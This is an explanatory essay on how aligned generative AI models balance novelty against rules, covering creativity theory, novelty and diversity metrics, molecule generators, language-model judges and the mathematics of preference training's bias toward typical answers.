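# Novelty and rule-following in aligned generative AI

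## What counts as a rule and what counts as novelty

Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, images, designs or molecules on request. The best known are large language models, which write by choosing one fragment of text after another. Companies align these models, which means training them further to follow people's instructions and preferences. Many requests to an aligned system require a result that obeys the rules of some field and is also new. For example, a chemist looking for a drug wants a molecule that can exist and that nobody has made before. Research on how well AI systems manage both draws on an older literature about creativity in people and machines, and takes much of its vocabulary from it.

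A model asked for a new joke can fail by repeating an old one that works or by making up a new one that doesn't. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) describe asking ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times in early 2023, using ten different wordings and a new conversation each time. They got 1,008 jokes, and over 90% were the same 25, most often the one about the scarecrow who wins an award for being "outstanding in his field". All 25 already existed, and an ordinary internet search finds them word for word. A few of the other jokes do look new, such as one about a man who puts his money in a blender because he "wanted to make time fly". ChatGPT had apparently combined two real jokes, one about a watch in a blender and one about cash in a freezer. The pun depends on the watch, so the new version has no punch line.

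Similarly, a program asked for a new drug-like compound might return aspirin, which a chemist can't use because it is already known. Or it might draw an impossible structure in which a carbon atom has five ordinary bonds, when carbon forms four.

### Originality and effectiveness

Psychology's standard definition of creativity requires both originality and effectiveness, as Runco and Jaeger wrote in a 2012 article. Originality alone is not enough because, as Kant put it, "there can be original nonsense" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity*, 2023).

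The formula does not specify the context, the norm or the judge. Colin (2017), in *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*, points out that originality is always relative to a context, meaning some group or history, and that effectiveness is relative to a norm. Colin compares Van Gogh with Betty, a New Caledonian crow that built a tool to reach food. Betty had never made such a tool or seen another crow make one, and the tool worked, so the crow counts as creative by its own history and goal. People judge Van Gogh against the history of art and the standards of today's critics.

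Some philosophers deny that something must be valuable to be creative. In an argument reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hills and Bird imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to serve its purpose, and hold that it may still be creative. This is a dispute about the word "creative", and someone who asked for a working joke or a stable molecule has no use for output that fails, whether or not it counts as creative.

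The wording matters more when researchers ask people to rate output. In a review of research on creativity and language models, Barbini reports studies in which originality predicted creativity ratings more strongly than usefulness did. People asked only "how creative is this?" may therefore rate original output highly even when it isn't very useful, so researchers who care about both qualities should ask about each separately.

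### New to whom, and by what route

The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, adds surprise to the definition of creative ideas, which must be new, surprising and valuable. She calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve has had a psychologically creative idea, even though Shakespeare had it first.

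A language model's joke can be new in at least three senses: new to the user, new relative to the model's training text, or new in the historical record. The scarecrow joke could easily be new only in the first sense. Claims about a model's originality mean little unless they specify the sense.

Boden then describes three ways of arriving at something new. One is to combine familiar ideas, as when a physicist compares the atom to the solar system. The other two depend on what Boden calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thought such as a school of painting, a branch of chemistry or the limerick. Exploring the space means finding something its rules already allow but nobody had noticed. Transforming the space means changing its rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible. The standard examples are Schoenberg giving up the rule that a piece of music must return to its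 home key, and the mathematicians who dropped Euclid's fifth axiom.

AI researchers have adopted this scheme. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) turns it into three search operations for language models: bring in structure from elsewhere, vary the candidate solution while keeping the rules, or change the rules that determine which solutions are allowed. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, sorts existing methods the same way, but states only that those in the last group, which challenge established assumptions, "potentially approach" transformation.

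Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, gives a good reason not to treat rule-changing as the only real creativity. A change of rules may admit just one extra, unimportant item, while a search within the old rules may find something valuable that everybody else had missed. *Creativity identified with transformation* quotes a passage in which Boden comes close to the view that only rule-changing counts, calling an idea "merely novel" if the rules behind familiar ideas could also have produced it. By that standard, almost no joke or drug molecule would count as really creative.

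### Is it a joke, and is it funny?

Boden's account does not say how to tell whether a particular program has succeeded. Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, proposes judging the output alone, as people usually do with human work. He first separates two meanings of "good". When researchers tested JAPE, an early program that made punning riddles, they asked human judges both "is this item a joke?" and "how funny is this item?". Ritchie gives every output a score between 0 and 1 on each question.

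Ritchie calls the score for belonging to the class typicality and the other score quality. Machine-learning researchers now use "typicality" for something narrower, the probability of a text under a model trained on ordinary text, so "class membership" is a safer name for Ritchie's idea. An item can score high on either one and low on the other. A weak pun is clearly a joke but isn't funny, while an item that hardly looks like a joke may get a big laugh. Ritchie, following Boden, treats output that is untypical and highly valued as a mark of greater creativity.

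Ritchie measures novelty against the inspiring set, the existing examples that guided a program's construction. The share of the program's output that falls outside this set measures how far it goes beyond copying. Ritchie's other criteria include the share of those new items that are good and the share that are both good and untypical. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of the inspiring set is the training data, which is so large that outsiders can rarely check an output against all of it. The criteria still apply to ChatGPT's 2023 jokes, most of which score well on class membership, reasonably on quality and close to zero on novelty.

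Wiggins separates the same questions within the creative system. A set of rules, R, determines which of all the things anyone could produce belong to the field. A search procedure, T, is how a particular creator moves from one idea to the next. A separate evaluation, E, determines which results are worth having. An expert organist who harmonises a chorale at sight in the style of Bach and a student struggling with the same exercise share R but differ in T.

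Separating the three lets us name different failures. If R admits plenty of good items but T never reaches them, Wiggins calls this generative uninspiration, and the remedy is to change the search. A model that keeps returning to the same 25 jokes fits this description well. If T produces items that R excludes, this is aberration. It is perfect if all the rule-breaking items are valuable as judged by E, productive if only some are, and pointless if none are. Pointless aberration calls for changing T so that the search stops producing such items. Perfect aberration is a reason to widen R, and productive aberration calls for changing both R and T.

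All of this requires an evaluation that is independent of the rules. Wiggins gives the example of the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring at a time when chemists thought in terms of open chains. The proposal broke the accepted pattern, but chemists judged a structure by whether it explained the chemical data, whatever its shape. If they had judged structures by their resemblance to known ones, they would have rejected the ring.

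### Hard rules, conventions and instructions

Benzene also shows that a field has more than one kind of rule. Kekulé kept carbon's four bonds, which are a hard rule (a requirement that an output either meets or fails), but gave up the open chain, which was a convention (a habit that good work in the field had usually followed until then).

Originality does not excuse breaking a hard rule. If one step of a formal proof does not follow, the proof fails, however elegant the rest is. Mathematicians can choose different axioms, as the inventors of non-Euclidean geometry did, but a proof offered as Euclidean must still respect Euclid's. Anyone may break a convention, however, and the result is then judged on its merits. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives move 37 by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as an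 example of creativity within the rules. The move was legal, but it astonished professional players because it went against what they had learned about good play.

People and models can easily mistake a convention for a hard rule. All but one of the 1,008 jokes that Jentzsch and Kersting collected were in question-and-answer form, though no rule of joking requires it. When they rewrote the 25 most common jokes as single sentences, they judged them about as funny as before.

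Instructions are a third sort of rule, and their force comes from the person who gives them. An instruction can bind the model as firmly as a hard rule, but whoever issued it can change or withdraw it. A user who asks for a joke about coffee may change the subject to tea, but the model may not do so on its own just because a tea joke would be fresher. A developer (a business that builds a product on top of a model) may also set limits, such as no crude jokes in an app for children, and the app's users normally cannot lift them.

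Instructions can encourage novelty. SemEval-2026 Task 1, a research competition in computer-written humour, requires jokes that meet set constraints and has people judge them. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), a paper by one of the entrants, explains that the constraints are partly meant to push models beyond memorised jokes. Jentzsch and Kersting had already seen this effect on a small scale. When asked for a joke about physics students, ChatGPT adapted an old one about teachers into a passable pun about two lab partners who broke up because there was no chemistry between them. But the further a topic was from familiar jokes, the more often the comic element disappeared.

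### How a base model becomes an assistant

A modern system is the product of several rounds of training and does not contain R, T and E as separate parts. Developers first train a base model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. The base model continues documents and has no particular tendency to help. Given a request for a coffee joke, it may write the joke, or it may add four more requests, because web pages also contain lists of requests.

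The stages that follow are called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to predict good answers to example requests. Next is preference training, in which people, or other models standing in for them, choose the better of two answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a second model that gives any answer a score, called the reward, and then adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains the assistant directly on the chosen and rejected answers. For mathematics and programming, the reward can instead come from a program that checks whether the output is correct, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests.

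A reward model only approximates what people like, so an assistant trained hard against it can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which grows as the assistant's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. A number written β sets the penalty's strength relative to the reward, so a higher β keeps the assistant closer to the reference model.

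In Wiggins's terms, preference training reshapes the search procedure with a rough copy of people's evaluations. The copy leaves out their reasons, because a choice between two jokes records only which one a person preferred. The losing joke may have had no punch line, ignored the word "coffee", or merely been odd, and the training signal is the same in all three cases. Mukherjee and Chang (2023), in *The Creative Frontier of Generative AI*, note more generally that the models learn from examples, with no explicit list of rules to separate fact from fiction. They argue that too much weight on novelty leads to invented falsehoods and too much on usefulness leads to memorised text. This is a reasonable warning, but it puts novelty and usefulness on a single scale as if they were opposites, when some text has neither, such as a popular misconception repeated word for word.

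### Novelty and diversity

Novelty is how far an output differs from what already exists. Diversity is how much a model's outputs for the same request differ from one another. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes samples that illustrate the difference. After standard fine-tuning, a model asked ten times for a funny joke gave the one about scientists not trusting atoms three times and one about a chicken at a séance four times. This is mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on a few of the many acceptable answers. The same model trained by a method meant to preserve diversity joked about a much wider range of subjects, including ducks, snowmen and an alligator in a vest. But the alligator joke (an "investigator") is an old playground joke, so it added diversity but not novelty relative to the historical record. Another sample, about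 squirrels and clothes left under trees, has no discernible point.

Conversely, a model could invent one excellent joke and tell it to every user, each of whom would hear something new. Something similar can happen when many people use the same tool. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which readers rated short stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from a language model. The stories also became more alike, which no single writer or reader would have noticed.

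More diversity is not always better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a range from random, unhelpful answers to repetitive ones, and observes that RLHF and DPO often move models toward the repetitive end. It attributes much of this to the people who compare the answers, who tend to prefer text that feels familiar.

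## How novelty is measured and judged

Claims that a model is original, or that it repeats itself, are usually based on a metric. Some metrics measure novelty and others measure diversity. Nonsense scores high on almost all of them because it resembles nothing that anyone has written. Researchers therefore need to judge quality separately, and they often use another language model to do it, though that model also makes mistakes.

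### Overlap with existing text

The simplest test of novelty is whether the same wording already appears somewhere. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and a text's n-gram novelty is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in some reference collection, such as the model's training data. The result depends heavily on n, because almost any two-word phrase is already on the web, while a run of twenty words rarely is unless somebody copied it.

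Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, avoid this problem by adding up results for many lengths. They define L-uniqueness as the share of a text's words that are not part of any run of L or more words found in the reference collection. Suppose someone writes "I put my money in the blender yesterday", and the longest part of it found on the web is "I put my money in the". If L is 5, six of the eight words belong to a matching run, so the uniqueness is 2/8, or 0.25. If L is 7, nothing matches and the uniqueness is 1. The Creativity Index is the sum of these values over a range of L. A text scores highly if even its short phrases are hard to find elsewhere.

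Lu and colleagues used a reference collection of 900 million web documents. They took extracts from novels, modern poems and famous speeches, and had language models write their own versions from an opening sentence. The human writers' index was on average 66.2% higher than the models'. The gap was widest for speeches (115.3%) and narrowest for poems (31.1%). Telling ChatGPT to be bold and original made no significant difference. The models were from the generation of GPT-3, ChatGPT and LLaMA 2, so the size of the gap is out of date. The comparison between versions of the same model is more useful here. RLHF lowered the index by 30.1% on average, and the drop was larger for exact matches than when the search also counted close paraphrases, so much of the loss was in wording.

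The index depends on which documents are in its reference collection. Hemingway's novels are on the web, so an unfiltered search would give them a score of zero. To avoid this, Lu and colleagues had to remove every document that copied or quoted the text they were scoring. The opposite error, which is harder to correct, occurs when a model copies a passage from a private source that the collection lacks, and the passage is counted as original.

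A more basic weakness is that the index does not measure whether text makes sense. Shuffling the words of the scarecrow joke would raise its score by breaking up its long runs, but the joke would no longer be funny.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how far n-gram novelty differs from what skilled readers value. In the study, 26 professional writers closely read short passages, half from *New Yorker* fiction and half written by the open models OLMo and OLMo-2. They judged whether individual phrases made sense alone, fitted the passage, and were original or surprising. A phrase counted as creative only if it met all three criteria. The study collected 8,618 judgments, including those from a small follow-up on newer models.

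N-gram novelty predicted creativity, with a rise of one standard deviation nearly doubling the odds that a writer would judge a phrase creative. Writers still judged phrases in the top quarter for n-gram novelty not creative about 91% of the time, but creative phrases are rare everywhere, and only about 7% of all judgments marked a phrase as novel. The top quarter has a somewhat higher share of creative phrases than the rest, but the difference is too small to justify using the measure alone.

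GPT-5 wrote of blessings said in a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs". This wording is very unusual, and the study lists it among the phrases that did not fit their passage. A human author's sentence, "Even when you're here, you're not here", is made of very common word sequences, but one of the writers praised it for conveying a narrator's emotional distance.

In text from the two OLMo models, but not in human text, more unusual phrases were less likely to fit their context. The follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 found an effect in the same direction, but it covered only ten passages and the result was not statistically significant.

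### Distance in meaning

Matching words also misses paraphrase, so an old joke counts as new if it is reworded. To catch paraphrases, researchers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from passages, designed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when the passages are unrelated.

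*LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) defines an output's novelty as the cosine distance between its embedding and that of the nearest passage in the base model's pretraining corpus. For an output y and embedding function φ, this is the minimum of 1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d)) over all passages d in the corpus.

They applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. A fast search first finds the 100 passages closest to each output, and a slower, more exact method then compares the output with those passages piece by piece. Finally, the researchers divide the output's similarity score by the typical score of human text written for the same task and absent from the corpus, because even unseen human text gets scores that vary with its length and subject. A final score of 1 means that the output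 is as close to the training data as human writing is, and a lower score means that it is more novel. When the researchers swapped one set of human answers for another, two of the models changed places in the ranking, although the main trends held.

Correct solutions to school mathematics problems stayed close to the training data, as expected when a hard rule leaves few ways to be right. Answers to general-knowledge questions and rewritten texts were further from it. More surprisingly, instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, made outputs more novel, whereas Lu and colleagues had found that alignment made them less novel.

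The two results can both be right, because they concern different models and different comparisons. Lu and colleagues looked mainly for matching words on the web, while Davydov and colleagues looked for matching meanings in the pretraining corpus, which does not include the examples used in later training. Asked one of their test questions, "How many people are in your family?", the tuned SmolLM2 replied that, as an AI, it has no personal experiences or family to describe. This is a stock chatbot reply, yet it scored 0.52, which is very novel. Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour taught in fine-tuning can raise the score. The reply is new relative to the pretraining corpus, but hardly new once the later training examples are counted.

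A test of whether the metric matches human intuition used 149 questions that the base and tuned versions of one SmolLM2 model had both answered correctly. One person read each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which, and chose the more novel or creative one. The choice agreed with the metric 83% of the time. This evidence is encouraging but thin, since it comes from one labeller, one pair of models and one kind of question. The tuned model's answers are also much longer in the published examples from this test, so a labeller who preferred fuller answers might have agreed with the metric too.

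Davydov and colleagues say the metric cannot easily separate novelty from noise, so they kept only correct answers where they could. Some doubtful cases still passed this filter. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base model answered that it is not harmful, while the tuned model warned of a blocked digestive system. The reference answer is that gum passes through. The automatic marking accepted both replies, and the warning scored as far more novel (0.51 against 4.88).

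### Spread among a model's own outputs

Measuring diversity requires no outside collection, because the outputs are compared with each other. The usual method is to embed each output, measure the distance between every pair and take the average. This average is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because it doesn't rise in proportion to variety. Suppose a large batch of stories falls into equal groups, with identical stories inside each group and nothing in common between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, two groups give an average distance of 0.5, four give 0.75 and eight give 0.875.

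Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrow a better scale from ecology, where researchers describe a habitat by its effective number of species. A forest with ten equally common species has an effective number of ten. If one species makes up nearly all of the trees, the number falls towards one. To do the same for stories or molecules, which do not come sorted into species, they start from a table K of similarities between every two outputs, with 1 for identical and 0 for unrelated. They divide the table by the number of outputs, n, and compute its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These are numbers that describe how the table's total splits into independent directions of variation, and here they always add up to 1. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

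VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If three of four outputs are identical and the fourth is unrelated to them, the eigenvalues of K/4 are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. The entropy is 0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386, or about 0.562. The score is the exponential of this, about 1.75, which means the batch is about as varied as 1.75 completely different outputs. The score is below 2, even though there are two distinct outputs, because one of them appears three times. The score would be 1 if all four outputs were identical and 4 if all were unrelated.

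The Vendi score also reflects variety that average dissimilarity misses. Suppose two shapes count as half similar if they share only their form or only their colour. A batch split equally between red circles and blue squares has an average dissimilarity of 0.5. A batch split equally among red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares has the same average, although its colour and form vary independently. The Vendi score is 2 for the first batch and about 2.8 for the second.

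The user of the score has to choose a similarity function, which determines what counts as variety. Two tellings of the same joke will count as different if the function compares vocabulary, but not if it compares subject matter. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes that computing the eigenvalues directly is slow for large batches, since the work grows with the cube of the number of outputs. Faster methods exist when the similarities come from embeddings. The score does not measure quality, so four strings of unrelated random words would also score close to 4. Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a measure of quality.

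### The Divergent Association Task

The Divergent Association Task (DAT), a quick psychological test of creative thinking, has the same difficulty. A person names ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. The score is the average distance between the embeddings of the first seven valid words, multiplied by 100. In people, DAT scores correlate with scores on older tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for a common object. Some researchers have reported that language models outperform people on the DAT.

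Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, compared a range of models with two baselines that they regard as having no creative ability. The first draws nouns at random from WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, and no family of models beat it at any setting. The second gives the same models an instruction that names the test and tells them to maximise the score. Most families did better with this instruction than with the ordinary one.

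The random baseline scores highest because the DAT measures only the distance between words, and words picked at random from a dictionary have little to do with one another. A person taking the test cannot sample a dictionary at random and has to search memory for remote ideas, which may be why the score is informative about people. A program can get the same result without that search. Rare words explain only part of the baseline's advantage. They can inflate distances in the embeddings the DAT normally uses, but the random nouns still scored highest when Nakajima and colleagues switched to embeddings that are less sensitive to rarity.

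Their alternative, the Conditional Divergent Association Task (CDAT), adds a cue word. The nouns must differ from one another but all relate to the cue. Given "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash offered words including "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and "inclusion". Novelty is still the average distance between the nouns, and appropriateness is their average similarity to the cue. A model's novelty counts only if its words are, on average, clearly closer to the cues than random nouns are.

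Across 539 cues, smaller and faster models generally scored higher on novelty, while larger ones gave answers closer to the cue. Nakajima and colleagues suggest that scale and alignment push models towards safe, predictable answers. They call this a hypothesis because they did not compare the same model before and after alignment.

The condition for appropriateness is also easy to meet. Every model met it, so the final ranking depends only on distance, and a model whose words were barely related to the cue could come first. Nakajima and colleagues also look at both scores together, which is more informative and shows that no model family was best on both.

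### Molecules

Rule-following is easier to measure in chemistry than in fiction, because a program can test one of the hard rules directly. Researchers commonly report three percentages for a model that generates molecules. Validity is the share of outputs that a chemistry program such as RDKit accepts as possible structures. Uniqueness is the share of valid molecules that remain after removing repeats. Novelty is the share that do not appear in the training set.

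Park and Koes (2026) tested six generators in *FragFlex* and left novelty out of the main comparison because it was nearly 100% for every model. Novelty is this high because there are so many possible drug-like molecules, with estimates running from about 10³³ to 10⁶⁰. Even a training set of a billion molecules would hold at most one in 10²⁴ of them, so a program that assembled valid structures at random would almost never reproduce a molecule from the set. Changing a single atom in a known drug is enough to make a molecule "novel". Because novelty is measured against the training set, a molecule can also count as novel even if chemists have known it for a century.

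The models do differ in validity and uniqueness, particularly in very large batches. Park and Koes drew ten million molecules from each of six models, four of which are shown in the table.

| Model | Valid | Unique, first 100,000 | Unique, all 10 million | Distinct valid molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiGress | 71.36% | 99.99% | 99.68% | 7,113,016 |
| JT-VAE | 99.75% | 99.25% | 89.40% | 8,916,975 |
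| FragDiffusion | 96.18% | 99.81% | 96.33% | 9,265,827 |
| FragFlex | 99.67% | 99.94% | 95.52% | 9,520,600 |

DiGress builds molecules atom by atom and rarely produces repeats, but more than a quarter of its output is chemically impossible. JT-VAE assembles ready-made fragments, and almost all of its output is chemically valid, but by ten million samples about a tenth of its valid molecules are repeats. At 100,000 samples, a more usual test size, almost none are, so a uniqueness figure means little without the sample size.

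A valid, unique and novel molecule can still be useless. Nearly all of FragDiffusion's molecules are valid, but on a standard estimate of how hard a molecule is to make, they average 6.8, the worst of the six models (FragFlex averages 3.0, and lower is easier). Uniqueness also counts two molecules that differ by one atom as entirely separate. Friedman and Dieng applied the Vendi score to generated molecules partly because it accounts for how similar they are.

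### Language models as judges

No program can test a story the way RDKit tests a molecule. Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model pick the better of two stories or score each one. This is useful only if the model's judgments match people's.

Language models and people often disagree about how original a text is. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's ratings of human-written stories with people's ratings on eleven qualities, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Only elaboration, the amount of developed detail, had a correlation above 0.30. The correlation for surprise was 0.01. The correlations for novelty, usefulness and effectiveness, which the standard definition of creativity combines, were not statistically significant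 either.

Saakyan and colleagues got better results from a narrower task. They gave models a passage and asked them to pick out the phrases that the professional writers had found novel. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, GPT-5 scored about 41 and random guessing about 10. The models were much worse at finding phrases that did not fit the passage. GPT-5 scored only about 14 on that task, though this was still well above the chance score of 2.

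GPT-5's counts of novel phrases also predicted which of two passages experts preferred, slightly better than the Creativity Index did. But each pair had one passage by a trained writer and one by a language model, both imitating the same famous author, so the counts may partly have reflected which passage was written by a human.

#### Do judges prefer predictable writing?

Many judges have been through the same kinds of training as the models they assess. If post-training makes a model write predictably, it might also make the model reward predictable writing in others, and a more original model would then get no credit. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites two earlier studies that give this concern some support. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that judges score text higher than people do when the judges find it easy to predict. Tutone and colleagues (2026) found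 that a judge preferred the typical style of AI writing to the less predictable style of human stories.

Both studies looked at finished models, so neither could show whether post-training had created the preference. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Every version wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. To measure a story's predictability, they gave it to a language model one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and recorded the probability the model had assigned to each token that came next. The story's surprise score is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and a low score means high typicality.

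Training made the models' stories more predictable. As measured by a model from the other family, stories from the trained versions were less surprising per token than the base model's, by 7 to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25% for Zephyr. But when the models judged which story was better, no trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. With only ten story prompts, growth of up to about 5 points on the most unequal pairs remains possible.

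This finding does not refute the earlier studies, because a judge can favour familiar text without having learned to do so in post-training. The OLMo-2 base model already slightly favoured the predictable story before any post-training, though the Zephyr judges showed no clear preference for it. The models are also small, at 7 billion parameters, and each pair compared stories from different training stages, so a preference for predictability is hard to separate from a preference for stories from a particular stage. The finding is evidence against one explanation of the bias in two families of models, but it does not establish how large the bias is in the much bigger models that now do most judging.

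A judge that prefers the predictable story may also be right. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried and failed to make pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. Instructing Zephyr to write something improbable produced melodrama that was no less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely words more often, did lower predictability, but in one of the resulting stories a map shows a river that, in the next line, "hasn't existed for centuries". The two researchers read four pairs sampled from this method blind, preferred the ordinary story in all four, and also found it more creative. A high surprise score is therefore poor evidence of novelty in any sense readers care about.

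#### Scrambled words and literary nonsense

Before relying on any judge, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked that it could tell a story from the same words in random order. Every version passed when the question was "which is better?" When it was "which is more creative?", both base models passed and every trained version failed. Most of the trained judges chose whichever text came first, but Zephyr after supervised fine-tuning confidently chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. The researchers interpret this to mean that the judge treats "creative" as "unusual", regardless of the text's quality.

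Changing one word of the question fixed this failure but not others. Even when asked which text was better, none of the judges reliably noticed that a story had been written for a different prompt. They were right only 50 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they cannot be relied on to tell whether a writer followed instructions. On the "creative" question, training also made the judges favour longer stories and, by the end of training, strengthened their preference for one display position. Researchers can reduce the effect of position by showing each pair in both orders, and can adjust for length.

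Much larger models have a related weakness. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes experiments by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, on OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Heilig began with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera, then swapped in words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He asked the models to rate the results out of ten for literary quality. They consistently rated nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on. One highly rated passage begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". Adding nonsense to an argument also changed how the models assessed it, sometimes for better and sometimes for worse.

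The result seems to conflict with *What is Good?* (2026), which finds that models judging literary quality are much more sensitive to structure and voice than to vocabulary alone. The material may explain the difference. That study used whole pieces, from classic literature to informal online posts, while Heilig's fragments had almost no structure to judge, which left mainly the impressive words. The study also finds that the reasons models give for their ratings do not always match the ratings themselves, so a judge's explanation is not a reliable way to catch the error.

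Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved in Heilig's work, doubts that people are very different from models in this respect, since any form of intelligence has blind spots. But a human critic who is too easily impressed by grand vocabulary affects only the work that critic reads, whereas developers use model judges to assess and train other models. Heilig warns that the preference for nonsense could pass from one version to the next. It is also difficult for outsiders to verify that a developer has fixed the problem. After Heilig published an earlier experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment" and suspected that OpenAI had taught the model to recognise them. If so, a good result on those phrases would no longer show that the model could recognise unfamiliar nonsense.

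## Why preference training favours the typical answer

A base model asked for a coffee joke can produce many different ones, while the assistant made from it often repeats the same few. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that traces this loss of diversity to preference training with DPO, after supervised fine-tuning had preserved it. Part of the reason is mathematical. The preference training objective has a known best solution, which shows which answers would become more likely even if the training went perfectly.

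### The best solution

Write x for a request, y for an answer, and π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives y in reply to x. Preference training looks for the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward, π_ref is the reference model, and the average is over answers that π produces. The KL term is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the same answers.

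If π can be any distribution at all, the best one is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. With a little algebra, the objective becomes β · (log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)). The first part does not depend on π. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other model can score as high.

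Z cancels when we compare two answers to the same request:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

After preference training, the odds between two answers depend on their odds under the reference model and on the gap between their rewards divided by β, so a small β magnifies the gap. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1 and show that DPO has the same optimum as RLHF.

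### When raters like familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper named after a prompting method for restoring diversity, argue that the people who compare answers lean towards familiar ones. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that they judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting tilt in preference data typicality bias. They model it by splitting the reward into the answer's real usefulness and a bonus for typicality:

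r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

The number α sets the size of the bonus. The last term is noise that depends only on the request, so it cancels. Now put this reward into the formula for π*. The bonus contributes a factor exp(α · log π_ref / β), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. The formula already contains π_ref once, so the powers add:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

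The sign ∝ means "proportional to". If α is zero, γ is 1 and the formula uses the reference model's probabilities unchanged. A positive α raises γ above 1, which increases the ratio between any two unequal probabilities. With γ = 2, for example, an answer that was three times as likely as an equally useful alternative becomes nine times as likely.

The derivation assumes that the same model is both the reference and the measure of typicality. In practice, the reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, while a base model is the better measure of what ordinary text looks like. The bonus still favours typical answers when the two models differ, but their probabilities no longer combine into a single exponent.

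#### The evidence from preference data

To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating, and measured each answer's average log-likelihood per token under two large base models. They estimated how well the difference in likelihood predicted which answer the raters found more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

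Raters moderately preferred the more typical answer. Among the matched pairs, a difference of one standard deviation in typicality raised the odds that they chose it by 42 to 47%.

Some of the measured bias towards typical answers may be a preference for better answers. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness or grammar, and a clear, grammatical answer is likely to be both more predictable and more helpful. Matching answers on correctness alone leaves these differences in the estimate of α. A second test has this weakness to a greater degree because its pairs were not matched for quality. Zhang and colleagues sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and found that the preferred answer was also the likelier one under a base model 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. In one of these datasets, GPT-4 had supplied the ratings.

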